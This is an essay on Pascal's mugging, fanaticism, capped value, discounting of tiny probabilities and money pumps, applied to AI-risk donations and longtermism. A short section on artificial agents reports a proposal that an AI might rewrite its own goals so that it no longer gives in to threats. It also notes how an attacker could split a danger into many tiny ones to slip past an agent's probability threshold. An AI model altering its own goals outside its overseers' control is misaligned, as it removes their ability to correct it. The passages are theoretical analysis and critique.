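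Anyone who accepts stochastic dominance and cares only about the total must therefore admit that remote events sometimes matter. A fanatic can restrict the principle to gambles with finitely many possible results, and Russell proves that this version still leads to fanaticism. But he can't find a reason to believe it that doesn't equally support the general version. *Tiny probabilities of great value* describes a more natural restriction, to remote events that are statistically independent of the choice. This avoids the contradiction, because the two places in Russell's example depend on the same coins. It still implies fanaticism, so Russell's result weakens the argument from Egypt but doesn't refute it.

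The Indus Valley argument has a more serious problem. It relies on a principle Russell calls Negative Reflection: if A will not be better than B whatever the answer to some question turns out to be, then A is not better than B now. Suppose an improved St Petersburg game creates one more life than the ordinary game at every step. The improved game is better by stochastic dominance. But a fanatic ranks an unplayed ordinary game above any finite number of lives, so whatever the improved game's result, they would prefer the ordinary game once they learned it. Negative Reflection then implies that the improved game isn't better. Fanaticism, stochastic dominance and Negative Reflection can't all be true, so nobody can use the last two to prove the first.

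Negative Reflection is open to doubt for a more ordinary reason, which Russell illustrates with a choice between a wilderness hike and a one-person show. Suppose neither is better than the other, and adding a free sticker to the hike doesn't make it better than the show. A coin toss that gives you the hike and the sticker on heads and the show on tails is better than one that gives you the show on heads and the hike on tails, because it offers the same chances of the hike and the show, plus a chance of a sticker. Yet once you know how the coin landed, neither toss has given you a better outcome than the other. People who believe some options are incomparable in this way have reason to reject Negative Reflection. If they do, they can't rely on Wilkinson's Indus Valley argument or on Russell's proof that the principle rules out fanaticism.

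A fanatic who gives up Negative Reflection still has to deal with a money pump. *Tiny probabilities of great value*, which credits the idea to Russell and Yoaav Isaacs, sets it out in these steps:

1. You own the improved St Petersburg game, which nobody has played yet.
2. You know that after you learn its result, someone will offer to exchange that result for an unplayed ordinary game and $100 of your money. You will accept, because any result is finite.
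3. Before the game, the same person offers to cancel that later deal for $50. Paying $50 and keeping the improved game is better than paying $100 and ending up with the ordinary one, so you pay.

You have spent $50 to keep something you could have kept for free by refusing both offers. Unlike Pascal's payment to the mugger, this is a sure loss. Better estimates wouldn't prevent it, because every probability in the example is exact.

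The pump depends on the game's infinite expected value. Suppose the game stops after 100 tosses and creates no lives if none of them lands heads. The ordinary game then has an expected value of 100 lives and the improved one 101. About 63 times in 64, the improved game produces 65 lives or fewer, and you would exchange the result for a new game. Otherwise it produces 129 or more, and you would keep the result. That choice raises your expected number of lives from 101 to about 192, so you would welcome the later offer and wouldn't pay anyone to cancel it.

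Surely nobody could run an unlimited game in practice, but that may not help a fanatic who also maximises expected value. If they have even a one-in-a-trillion credence that an offer of a game with infinite expected value is real, the offer still has infinite expected value. *Tiny probabilities of great value* leaves open whether cases like this should change anyone's mind about finite ones. They do show that people with an unbounded scale of value can't keep every principle that makes fanaticism look reasonable. People who reject fanaticism have to give up some of those principles too, and several of their theories are also open to money pumps.

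### Refusing without a rule against paying

Someone can deny that rationality requires fanaticism without claiming that it requires the opposite. In *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, Tarsney (2023) uses "anti-fanaticism" for the view that people must limit the weight they give small probabilities, so that in at least some cases they must prefer a sure good to a small chance of a prize, however large the prize. Permissivism holds that rationality requires neither fanaticism nor anti-fanaticism.

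Tarsney also thinks the usual examples are too simple. Humanity may already have an 80% chance of surviving, and a donation to work on preventing extinction might raise it to 80.0001%. Voters are in a similar position, since a candidate usually has a fair chance of winning with or without any one person's vote. In both cases, the choice makes a tiny difference to a probability that isn't itself tiny. A rule against being swayed by tiny probabilities would have to cover these cases too to matter much in practice.

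He proves that such a rule leads to circular preferences. Suppose a woman will live 1,001 happy years for certain, and she always accepts a one-in-1,000 risk in exchange for an extra year, however much she could lose. A lottery draws one of 1,000 equally likely numbers. The first trade gives her one more year unless number 1 comes up, in which case she loses 1,000 years. The second trade does the same with number 2, and so on. After all 1,000 trades, she is certain to live 1,000 years, one fewer than she started with.

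She accepts them all. By the end, she has gained 1,000 years and lost 1,001 on each number, so she will live 1,000 years for certain, when she would rather have the 1,001 she began with. She has suffered a sure loss because she gave small probabilities too little weight. The proof assumes little beyond her rule: any outcome could be slightly better, a better outcome for certain is preferable to a worse one for certain, and rational preferences don't run in a circle.

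If she ignored only risks smaller than one in $10^{15}$, completing the circle would take at least $10^{15}$ trades, or about 32 million years at one trade a second. Tarsney accepts that this makes circular preferences less alarming, but he still regards them as a serious drawback.

The same trades give limited support to fanaticism. If the woman must always either prefer one option or regard the two as equally good, and her preferences are transitive, then she has to refuse at least one of the trades, giving up a sure extra year to avoid a one-in-1,000 risk. This doesn't commit her to accepting every long shot, and Tarsney doubts that she must be able to rank every pair of options.

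He recommends permissivism to people who find fanaticism hard to accept. On his version, the woman can start with no preference about most of the trades and let each choice settle her later preferences. She could accept 999 trades and refuse the last, because it would leave her with a certain 1,000 years instead of the original 1,001. At that point, she has a 99.9% chance of living 999 years and a 0.1% chance of living 2,000. She has avoided a sure loss, but she is almost certain to end up two years worse off. Avoiding sure losses is therefore quite a low standard, and Pascal still meets it if he pays the mugger once.

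Permissivism allows Pascal to keep his wallet without implying that everyone who would pay is irrational. Tarsney acknowledges that he has given no reason to prefer permissivism to fanaticism, apart from how counterintuitive fanaticism is.

### Would the loss survive perfect estimates?

To tell whether a loss counts against expected-value reasoning or only against how people apply it, we can suppose that every credence is exactly what the evidence supports. The funder who picks the highest of 200 estimates would then stop overpaying, and Pascal would stop falling for ordinary promises from the frauds his reputation attracts. These losses are good reasons for a funder to change how it makes and uses estimates, but they aren't evidence that it is pursuing the wrong goal.

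The devil's customer would still die that night, because the story already gives the correct probability at every step. The $50 paid to keep the improved game would still be lost. The customer's death shows what the theory recommends, and anyone who finds that unacceptable has a reason to reject an unbounded scale of value or the rule of maximising it. The $50 loss shows the stronger result that a fanatic who follows stochastic dominance can lose for certain, at least where gambles of infinite expected value are on offer.

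Pascal can test whether he objects to the credence or to the theory by imagining a fair lottery with $10^{16}$ tickets, a prize of $10^{18}$ happy days and a ticket price of one wallet. He can count the tickets and watch the draw. If he would buy a ticket but wouldn't pay the mugger, he objects to the credence. If he would refuse both, he disagrees with the theory, and more accurate estimates won't change his mind.

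## Would ignoring tiny probabilities or capping value prevent it?

Someone who would refuse a ticket in that fair lottery can change the theory by capping value, so that the prize counts for less, or by treating very small probabilities as zero. Either change lets Pascal keep his wallet, but both have drawbacks, and neither protects much against claims that sound reasonable.

### A ceiling on value

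If value is capped at $B$, an expected-value reasoner will refuse any claimant whose claim has a credence below $c/B$, where $c$ is the value of what the claimant asks for. With a cap of ten billion lives and a demand worth one life, the reasoner refuses whenever the credence is below one in ten billion, however many lives the claimant mentions. Balfour's stranger wants only £2, or about one two-thousandth of a life, so the threshold in his case is one in 20 trillion. Pascal's credence of one in a quadrillion is one-fiftieth of that, so the mugging fails.

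The stranger could ask for less, though. At the same credence, paying him is still worth up to a hundred-thousandth of a life, or about five cents' worth of bednets. A commenter under the forum post *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* argues that capping value limits what a mugger can offer, but that for any probability there is still some price worth paying.

Capping value does little to prevent exploitation if the cap is high. Kosonen (2022), in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, imagines Satan offering Pascal a series of coin tosses. Each tails brings everyone on Earth 50 years of torture, and the offers can go on for a billion years. The chance that heads ever comes up is one in a googolplex, but the reward would be a thousand googolplex happy planets, so Pascal accepts. Kosonen notes that Pascal would accept even if his scale of value had limits, provided they were distant enough.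 Balfour's mugging would also work unchanged if value were capped at $10^{16}$ lives.

A low ceiling has an obvious cost. If value simply stops at ten billion lives, saving 20 billion people is no better than saving ten billion. A smoother rule lets $n$ lives count as

$$u(n) = \frac{Bn}{B+n}$$

With $B$ at ten billion, 1,000 lives count as almost exactly 1,000, ten billion count as five billion, and $10^{16}$ count as just under ten billion. More lives are now always better, but each additional life counts for less. After $10^{16}$ lives, one more counts as a trillionth of a life.

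Tarsney (2026), in *Small Probabilities and High Stakes*, points out that a ceiling on the total value of the world can make people *more* willing to back long shots. Suppose early extinction would leave the total near zero, while survival would bring $10^{16}$ lives and take it almost to the ceiling. Saving 1,000 people then counts in full only if humanity dies out early, because if humanity survives, the total is already near the ceiling and saving them adds almost nothing to it.

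| Chance of early extinction | What saving 1,000 lives counts for | Cut in extinction risk that counts for as much |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 200 | one in 50 million |
| 1% | 10 | one in a billion |
| 0.1% | 1 | one in ten billion |

A funder in the last row would give up 1,000 lives for any cut in the risk larger than one in ten billion. If the cap applied only to what the funder's own grant achieved, the cut would have to be larger than one in ten million. What the cap applies to can therefore matter as much as how high it is.

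Kosonen also shows that ceilings can favour options that are better for no one and worse for some. Suppose a coin toss will save either all of 20 billion people or none of them, so each has a 50% chance of survival. The alternative is to save nine billion for certain, chosen by lottery, which gives each a 45% chance. Everyone would prefer the coin toss for their own sake. Under the smooth rule, however, the toss counts as 3.3 billion lives and the lottery as 4.7 billion. Tarsney doesn't find this kind of result decisive, and he seems right, because a person can reasonably want to avoid the case in which nobody survives, even if that lowers each individual's chance of survival.

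### Treating tiny probabilities as zero

The other proposal dates from 1714, when Nicolaus Bernoulli, Daniel's cousin, wrote that very improbable cases should be counted as zero. He was trying to solve the St Petersburg problem, which he had invented. The philosopher Bradley Monton revived the idea in 2019 and named it "Nicolausian discounting". He argues that people who maximise expected utility in cases like the St Petersburg game and Pascal's mugging can needlessly end up poor and close to death. In his view, they should instead set very small probabilities to zero before they calculate, whatever the payoff.

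If Pascal ignores probabilities below one in ten billion, Bostrom's mugger gets nothing from him, however large the promised reward. But it is hard to say what the threshold should apply to. Kosonen compares versions that apply it to outcomes, to states of the world, or to the extremes of a gamble.

The naive version drops each *outcome* whose probability is below the threshold. A comment on *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* gives a counterexample. Suppose an unhealthy diet adds a one-in-a-million risk of each of a million diseases. Someone with a threshold of one in 100,000 would ignore every one of them, although the chance of catching at least one is about 63% if the risks are independent. If the same person treated getting any of the diseases as a single outcome, they would change their diet.

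Discounting *states* means ignoring improbable ways the world might turn out. This has a similar problem, because a state can always be described in more detail. "The coin lands heads" has a probability of one half, but "the coin lands heads and tonight's winning lottery number is 4,815,162" may fall below the threshold. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, adds that people who exclude improbable states become indifferent between a small risk and a much smaller one, and between a bad result and a far worse one at the same odds. A partial remedy is to let the ignored probabilities break ties, so that a person at least reduces a risk when doing so has no downside.

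*Tail* discounting avoids the problem of description. It ranks all possible outcomes from worst to best and ignores a small slice of probability, say 0.01%, at each end. Dividing an outcome into smaller ones no longer matters, because the pieces stay next to each other in the ranking. The million diseases still count, and Bostrom's $10^{18}$ happy days are ignored because they fall in the top slice.

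Tail discounting would not stop Balfour's stranger from getting his pint. If Pascal thinks humanity has a 20% chance of dying out anyway, buying the pint moves one quadrillionth of the probability from extinction to survival. That shift is about a fifth of the way up the ranking from worst outcome to best, far from either end, so tail discounting leaves its value almost unchanged. Tarsney makes the same objection about public efforts to reduce extinction risk, where he writes that tail discounting is just as fanatical as ordinary expected value.

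He describes a stricter rule under which you would refuse the pint. It compares two options at each point in their rankings and ignores any advantage that covers too narrow a stretch of probability. But it produces circular preferences, like those that led the woman in his earlier example to make 1,000 trades and lose a year of life. Cibinel (2023) argues that every precise form of discounting either gives fanatical verdicts itself or ranks options in a circle. Letting the threshold vary with context doesn't help.

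### Paying for the nets twice

People who ignore tiny probabilities are also vulnerable to a money pump. Suppose a funder ignores probabilities below one in 1,000 and has a one in ten chance of receiving a budget next month. If the money arrives, the funder can either buy nets that are certain to save 1,000 lives or pay for research that has a one in 500 chance of saving a million.

If the money arrives, the funder will choose the research, because a one in 500 chance of success is above its threshold and the project saves 2,000 lives in expectation. But today the chance that the money both arrives and leads to successful research is one in 5,000, which the funder treats as zero. The nets still have a one in ten chance of saving 1,000 people, so the funder would pay a lawyer today to make sure that any money goes to nets. It would then have spent money on something it could have had for free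 by choosing the nets next month.

Kosonen calls this the Independence Money Pump, after the principle that the funder violates. Under Independence, if you prefer one option to another, you should still prefer it when both depend on the same coin toss. Someone who maximises expected utility with a ceiling on utility satisfies the principle and can't be exploited this way. This pump requires only a grant that may not arrive, whereas the $50 pump against fanatics requires infinite expected value.

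Kosonen considers three possible escapes:

- **Myopic choice:** the funder doesn't predict what it will do next month. It then sees no reason to pay the lawyer, but someone who never looks ahead is easy to exploit in other ways.
- **Resolute choice:** the funder plans today to buy the nets and keeps to the plan, although next month it would prefer the research. Tarsney doubts that an old plan has the authority to overrule a preference the funder has formed rationally since.
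- **Self-regulation:** the funder refuses any step that belongs to a plan it knows is worse than another one open to it. That rules out paying the lawyer, but leaves the funder on course for the research, which it thinks worthless today.

Kosonen still regards the pump as a difficult challenge for discounters. Barrett's *In Defence of Moderation* is more hopeful about views that reject fanaticism. It argues that some of the objections apply only to the less plausible versions of these views, and that the more general objections are also problems for fanatics. The $50 pump supports that point, but it doesn't show which version a funder should use.

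### Where would the threshold lie?

The forum post *Thresholds for Pascal's Mugging?* observes that people have argued a great deal about how to answer the mugger but much less about where a principled threshold would be. It first considers having no threshold and accepting that there are only good and bad bets. Another option is to ignore infinite values, but this wouldn't stop Bostrom's mugger, whose powers are finite.

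*Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* tries to derive a threshold from the idea that expected value makes sense because results average out. Its rule is to ignore an outcome's probability if you should expect the outcome less than once across all the similar deals you could make in your life. Someone who accepted one deal a second for 60 years would ignore any probability below about one in 1.9 billion.

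The post admits that a limit of one expected occurrence is too high, because it would suggest not wearing a seat belt. A limit of a hundredth or a thousandth would justify wearing one, but then the number is chosen to give the answer people wanted. A commenter adds that the rule makes behaviour change abruptly at the limit. Under the rule, someone with 80 years to live should devote everything to preventing an immense disaster that strikes every 79.99 years and nothing to preventing one that strikes every 80.01 years. Another commenter replies that uncertainty about how long one will live would smooth out this change, but that doesn't show where the limit should be.

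More seriously, ignoring tiny probabilities can itself make people exploitable. A commenter proposes an "Inverse Lottery" in which 10,000 people each receive $1 for taking a ticket, and one of them, chosen at random, must pay $20,000. People who ignore one-in-10,000 risks will all take tickets, and the organiser will make $10,000.

The mugger exploits people who give tiny probabilities too much weight, but people who ignore them can also be exploited. Lowering the threshold doesn't prevent this, because a large risk can be divided into even smaller ones. Suppose a laboratory ignores risks below one in ten billion, and someone pays it a penny each time it runs an experiment with a one-in-100-billion chance of killing everyone. Each run causes 0.08 expected deaths. After a million runs, the laboratory has earned $10,000 and taken a one-in-100,000 chance of human extinction, which is 80,000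 expected deaths. It could have avoided this by treating the million runs as one decision, but then it would need a rule for what counts as one decision.

### Requiring only dominance

A third approach neither caps value nor ignores tiny probabilities. In *Exceeding Expectations* (2019), Tarsney asks how much of expected-value reasoning would still hold if the only firm rule were never to choose a stochastically dominated option.

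If only the grant's own effects counted, almost no expected-value recommendations would survive. Bednets are more likely than extinction research to save at least one life, and the research is more likely to save eight billion, so neither dominates. But the funder is also uncertain about how much value the world contains apart from the grant, which Tarsney calls background uncertainty. It played a similar role in the distant-planet example, but here it doesn't depend on whether the research succeeds.

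Let $X$ be the background value, $c$ the sure gain, and $V$ the prize that the long shot wins with probability $p$. The long shot is at least as likely to bring the total up to a level $t$ if

$$p \times P(t - V \le X < t) \;\ge\; P(t - c \le X < t)$$

The left side is the chance that the background falls short of $t$ and the prize makes up the difference. The right side is the same chance for the sure gain. For the long shot to dominate, the inequality has to hold at every level $t$, and strictly at some.

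For the nets and the research, $c$ is 1,000 lives, $p$ is one in a million and $V$ is eight billion lives. If the background follows a distribution with exponential tails on both sides, a standard deviation of about 1.4 billion lives is enough for the research to dominate. Anyone who thinks there may be life in other galaxies is surely more uncertain than that. They would have to choose the research even under the smooth ceiling on the world's total value, because that rule never ranks a dominated option first.

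The formula also shows why tiny probabilities are different. The probability that multiplies $p$ on the left can't exceed 1, so the long shot can dominate only if the background is so spread out that no stretch of length $c$ has a probability above $p$. The size of the prize doesn't affect that condition, so the mugger can't meet it by promising more. If Bostrom's Pascal cares only about his own happiness, dominance would not require him to pay unless he were uncertain about his other happy days on a scale of about $10^{16}$ days, which is more uncertainty than any human life involves.

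Someone who cares about everyone has less protection. With a background curve of the same shape, Balfour's Pascal would have to buy the pint if his uncertainty had a standard deviation of about 700 billion lives, or 70 trillion once he allows for a later extinction. A large universe could make him that uncertain. If the background followed a bell curve instead, no standard deviation would be large enough to require the purchase, because at very low levels the small sure gain would always be more likely to make the difference.

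Tarsney concludes that the most extreme gambles are *optional*. Dominance permits a funder to refuse them, but it doesn't prevent a funder that wants to keep multiplying probabilities by values from accepting them. In his 2026 book, he still allows people to use any bounded scale that always ranks more value higher, but he adds that it is irrational to be a complete fanatic or to ignore every tiny shift in probability. He also argues that in practice dominance will very often require the option with the highest expected value.

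### Smaller claims

An applicant who knows the rules can adapt to them. Suppose the funder caps value at ten billion lives and ignores probabilities below one in a million. An applicant who used to claim a one-in-ten-million chance of saving 80 billion present and future people now scores zero. They can leave out future generations and say that the research has a one-in-500,000 chance of saving the eight billion people alive today. The new claim sounds more modest, but its expected value is 16,000 lives, twice that of the old claim and 16 times that of the nets.

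The rules do make the applicant's work harder, because an applicant can no longer win by adding a sentence about future generations, and the funder can ask how the research would produce a one-in-500,000 chance of success. But no record of past cases can show whether the chance is one in 500,000 or one in five million. The threshold also gives applicants a reason to round up, because an honest estimate of one in 1.1 million scores zero, while one in 900,000 scores about 8,900 lives.

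Neither rule affects a claim given a 1% chance of being true. A 1 in 100 chance of saving everyone alive is worth 80 million lives in expectation, with or without the cap. Pascal's mugger can exploit this on a smaller scale by asking for £2 and promising £300 tomorrow. If Pascal thinks there is a 1 in 100 chance that the man will return, the offer has an expected value of £3, and only a better estimate of the man's honesty could stop Pascal from accepting it.

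Both rules also miss most honest errors. The inflated figure at the top of the funder's 200 estimates was under 2,000 lives, far below any cap worth considering. In the simulated ranking of threats to humanity, the top threat's true probability was below one in a million, but its estimated probability was above 6%, so a one-in-a-million threshold would not have excluded it. Selecting the top-ranked threat had favored an overestimate before anyone could apply the threshold.

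### Limits for artificial agents

Yudkowsky's first version of the mugging was about a machine, and a few authors have proposed building such limits into machines. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, suggest that an advanced AI might impose them on itself. In their example, someone threatens a machine that wants as many paperclips as possible with the eradication of paperclips throughout the universe. A credence of $10^{-12}$ in the threat could be enough to make the machine give in, so it might change its own goals until giving in no longer served them. This is a short passage in a theoretical paper, and it concerns threats, while Bostrom's mugger makes a promise.

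Razdan proposes a more specific design in *Bounding the Long Tail*, a preprint that has not been peer-reviewed. The agent ignores any outcome whose probability is below a threshold. That threshold should be at least as high as the probability that the agent's own reasoning has failed, perhaps $10^{-10}$. The agent also keeps a running estimate of how often people try to deceive it, and its designers may add a cap on value.

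Razdan defends the threshold by arguing that no evidence could make a hypothesis below it credible, because a malfunction would always explain the evidence better. This claim is too strong. In a lottery with a trillion tickets, each number has a $10^{-12}$ chance of winning, yet an agent that reads the result should believe it, because a malfunction would have had to produce that particular number out of a trillion. The design also screens outcomes one at a time, so an attacker could divide a 1% danger into a billion dangers of $10^{-11}$ each, and the agent would discard them all.

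Neither paper reports an experiment. Razdan leaves testing different thresholds in simulated environments with deceptive actors to future work. Those actors should know the threshold, because a real attacker who knew it would avoid fantastic promises. For example, a forged invoice that the agent thinks has a one in ten chance of being genuine would pass the threshold.

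## Does concern about AI and other speculative technologies rest on this reasoning?

Critics often accuse people who worry about an AI catastrophe of falling for a Pascal's mugging. They say these people take the danger seriously only because the imagined disaster is so large, and would never act on such a low probability if the stakes were ordinary. In *Pascal's Mugging and AI Safety*, the programmer Bram Cohen imagines a planet whose people pay every con artist claiming to be an alien with a fortune to share, until the economy collapses. The journalist Tom Chivers, who wrote a book about AI risk, thinks AI is a plausible existential risk, but he told an interviewer in 2021 that he felt as if he were in a Pascal's mugging.

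The usual reply is that the probability isn't tiny. Lewis (2022), in *Most small probabilities aren't Pascalian*, points out that people routinely insure or protect themselves against one-in-a-million risks, and that most people who work on AI safety think the danger is much more likely than that. *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* rejects the argument that a one-in-a-sextillion chance of improving the future should outweigh everything else. It also rejects using that argument to dismiss all work on existential risk.

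### How likely do experts think a catastrophe is?

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI in the next 100 years at one in ten. His figures were one in 30 for engineered pandemics, about one in 1,000 for nuclear war and about one in a million for an asteroid or comet. Astronomers' records support the asteroid figure, but the AI figure is mostly Ord's judgement.

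In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in which AI experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records on short-term questions, estimated such risks and tried to persuade one another. In a much larger survey in 2023, Grace and colleagues collected predictions from 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). Asked for the probability of "future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of our species, the 1,321 who answered gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%.

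More recent figures come from a standing panel, which *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes as 339 experts from industry, universities and policy. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports the panel's survey of 19 May to 10 June 2026, which asked about an AI catastrophe that kills over a tenth of humanity within five years. The forecasters gave separate answers for slow progress, in which AI is only a capable assistant by 2030, and rapid progress, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans.

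| Who answered | Year | Outcome | Estimate (median for groups) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord | 2020 | Existential catastrophe from AI within 100 years | 10% |
| 29 AI experts in the tournament | 2022 | AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive by 2100 | 3% |
| 88 superforecasters | 2022 | The same | 0.38% |
| 30 AI experts in the tournament | 2022 | AI kills over 10% of people within five years, by 2100 | 12% |
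| 88 superforecasters | 2022 | The same | 2.1% |
| 1,321 AI researchers | 2023 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment, no deadline | 5% |
| Expert panel | 2026 | AI kills over 10% of people within five years, by 2100 | 2% if progress is slow, 10% if rapid |

Estimates of AI risk depend heavily on which outcome experts are asked about. The tournament's experts thought AI was four times as likely to kill a tenth of humanity as to leave fewer than 5,000 survivors. In a separate study, reported by the University of Queensland (2026), experts gave 18 of 24 types of AI risk more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if nobody acts to reduce them. But losses of over $100 billion counted as a catastrophe, even if nobody died. MIT FutureTech, which published the results, asked each expert to divide 100 points among five levels of harm and then averaged the answers, so a few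 very worried experts could raise the averages considerably.

Survey results also depend on who answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a public event at Harvard gave a mean estimate of 50.5% beforehand on a question adapted from the 2023 survey. People who attend an event about AI risk are probably more worried than most. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports critics' complaint that such speculation distracts from harms AI already causes, including discrimination and loss of privacy. AI Impacts' *FAQ* defends the 2023 survey by noting that four versions of the extinction question gave similar medians, three of 5% and one of 10%. That suggests researchers have a fairly stable opinion, although it could still be wrong.

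The disagreement is also wide. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, which had 22 participants, the concerned group gave a 20% chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 and the sceptical group gave 0.12%. Even the sceptics' figure is about one in 830, far above the $10^{-16}$ that Bostrom's Pascal assigned to the mugger. If that figure were 1,000 times too high, the risk would still be above one in a million. The simulated ranking of threats to humanity shows how the error could be larger, but people who hold these credences aren't knowingly acting on a minute chance of catastrophe.

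### A high risk can still leave a donor with tiny odds

*AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high* shows why the usual reply is incomplete. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe.) In its example, everyone knows that God will toss a coin at the end of time and send all people to heaven if it lands heads and to hell if it lands tails. A stranger offers to make it land heads in return for your wallet. The chance of hell is 50%, but you shouldn't pay, because the stranger almost certainly can't affect the coin.

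What matters to a donor is the probability that the donation prevents the catastrophe. If $R$ is the risk and $f$ is the fraction of it that an action removes, then

$$P(\text{the action prevents the catastrophe}) = R \times f$$

Suppose $R$ is 1%, and a $10,000 donation would lower it by one ten-millionth of its value. The donation has a $10^{-9}$ chance of preventing the catastrophe. If the catastrophe would kill all eight billion people now alive, the donation saves eight lives in expectation. The same money spent on bednets would save about two, at GiveWell's figure of $5,500 per life. The donation therefore has the higher expected value, even though it has a 99.9999999% chance of preventing nothing.

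No action can reduce a risk by more than its full amount, so the size of the risk limits what any action can achieve. Raising $R$ from 1% to 50% would multiply the donation's value by 50 if $f$ stayed the same. But two people who agree that the risk is 1% could easily disagree about $f$ by a factor of a million, because nobody has measured how much a dollar of safety research reduces the risk of extinction, and surveys of the probability of catastrophe don't measure this either.

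A commenter under the post replies that people usually make the mugging charge against action by society. There, the size of the risk is a good answer if society can do something about it. A law that cut a 1% risk of catastrophe to 0.9% would have a one-in-1,000 chance of preventing the catastrophe and would save eight million lives in expectation. A government could not ignore that chance under any of the thresholds in the previous section. But a citizen whose campaigning raises the law's chance of passing by one in a million again has only a $10^{-9}$ chance of preventing the catastrophe.

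Another commenter adds that safety work can also cause a catastrophe, for instance by helping companies build more powerful systems sooner. If the $10,000 donation had a $10^{-9}$ chance of preventing the catastrophe and a $0.9 \times 10^{-9}$ chance of causing it, it would save 0.8 lives in expectation instead of eight, and the nets would save more.

### Is it like voting?

The Effective Altruism Forum's entry on Pascal's mugging compares AI safety research with voting, which few people regard as a case of Pascal's mugging. Gelman, Silver and Edlin estimated that the average American voter had a one-in-60-million chance of deciding the 2008 presidential election. If the better candidate would be worth $100 to each of 330 million people, a vote at those odds has an expected value of $550 to the country, which is a good return on an hour spent waiting in line.

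The donor's odds of one in a billion are about 17 times longer, but the reason for the long odds matters more. One vote is unlikely to be decisive because millions of people vote, but all the votes together determine who wins. The donation is similar if it is one of many that together would reduce the risk. A million donations of $10,000 might pay for research that cuts the risk from 1% to 0.9%, an average reduction of one in a billion per donation.

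The comparison fails if $10^{-9}$ is instead the donor's credence that this kind of research could work at all. A million donations would then all depend on the same unlikely idea and would almost certainly fail together, like repeated payments to Bostrom's mugger.

Analysts can also estimate the chance of a tied election from polls and past results, and voters know which candidate their vote helps. The donor may not know how likely the research is to matter or whether it will help. The comparison with voting therefore works best for projects whose combined effect somebody can estimate, such as a well-understood security measure that many companies still need to adopt.

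### Lives now and lives to come

Longtermism is the view that effects on the far future should often decide what people do now. In the 2019 version of *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill suppose that $1 billion of well-targeted grants could reduce the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 0.001%, or one in 100,000. Their argument counts future people, but the same figure also supports an argument that counts only people now alive.

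A one-in-100,000 reduction saves 80,000 present lives in expectation, for $12,500 each. That is a little over twice what GiveWell estimates it costs to save a life with bednets, so a donor who counted only present lives would buy the nets. But governments normally spend far more than that to prevent a death, and American agencies typically value preventing one at over $10 million. The $1 billion in grants would save 3,400 of about 340 million Americans in expectation, a benefit worth $34 billion at $10 million per life.

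Shulman and Thornley argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* (2023) that ordinary cost-benefit analysis justifies much more spending on catastrophic risks, without any special concern for future generations. Whether it justifies these grants depends on whether they would reduce the risk by about one in 100,000.

In Greaves and MacAskill's argument, $10^{15}$ people are still to come, so the same $1 billion saves ten billion lives at ten cents each. *Axiological Cluelessness* (Kruus, 2025) quotes several similar calculations. Bostrom argued in 2013 that reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred times as much as a million lives. In a later version of their paper, Greaves and MacAskill take $10^{24}$ as their main estimate of the future population, so Bostrom's reduction would save $10^{16}$ lives.

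The two arguments depend on very different probabilities. If we count only people now alive, as in the original choice between nets and extinction research, the research needs a one-in-eight-million chance of success to match the nets. If we also count $10^{24}$ future people, a chance of one in $10^{21}$ is enough. Nobody can tell a proposal with a one-in-$10^{21}$ chance from one with no chance at all. We can therefore use the first argument to reject bad proposals, but the second would justify almost any proposal that mentioned extinction.

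Tarsney examines the far-future argument in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (2023). His models include later events that cancel the effect of an action taken today. For example, humanity might survive this century thanks to a donation and then die out for another reason. If the chance of such an event is one in 1,000 each year, the donation's effect lasts about 1,000 years on average, even if the Earth stays habitable for a billion years.

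But if a donor gives a one-in-1,000 credence to a future so stable that its yearly chance of ending is only one in a billion, the expected duration rises to about a million years, and 99.9% of it comes from that one unlikely possibility. Tarsney concludes that longtermism does well if people maximise expected value and accept relying on minute probabilities. On some plausible views of the future, however, its advantage over helping people now depends heavily on those probabilities. This is a more apt version of the mugging charge, because it applies even if the risk of catastrophe this century is high.

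A high risk can itself weaken the case. In *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023), the philosopher David Thorstad considers a world in which each century that humanity survives has value $v$ and each carries the same risk $r$ of extinction. The expected value of the future is

$$v(1-r) + v(1-r)^2 + \dots = \frac{v(1-r)}{r}$$

Lowering this century's risk, $r$, by a fraction $f$ raises the chance of surviving the century by $fr$. A world that survives it has an expected value of $v/r$, counting that century, so the gain is $fr \times v/r$, or $fv$. Even removing all of this century's risk therefore adds only $v$, the value of one century. With a risk of 20% and ten billion lives a century, a reduction of a millionth of a percentage point is worth 500 lives. Using Greaves and MacAskill's lowest population estimate, $10^{14}$, the same reduction is worth a million lives.

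Longtermists usually reply that the risk won't stay the same. Ord and others believe that humanity is passing through a "time of perils", after which it will be much safer. Assuming $10^{14}$ future lives, even a 1% credence in this view would make the same reduction worth about 10,000 lives. Thorstad answers that this argument works only if the risk becomes very low and stays low for a very long time, and he thinks the usual reasons for expecting that are weak. A donor who relies on the longtermist reply therefore needs evidence about future centuries as well as about AI.

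The computer scientist Vaden Masrani goes further in *A Case Against Strong Longtermism* (2020), arguing that expected values over all possible futures are meaningless because there are infinitely many futures. That is too strong, since mathematicians routinely assign probabilities to infinitely many outcomes, such as the number of coin tosses before the first tail. People can also sort the futures into a few groups, such as those in which humanity survives until 2100 and those in which it doesn't. Masrani's other objection, that people should favour the present because they know how to affect it reliably, is harder to dismiss. A charity that distributes bed nets can count deaths and correct its mistakes, but nobody today can observe how their actions affect the year 1,000,000.

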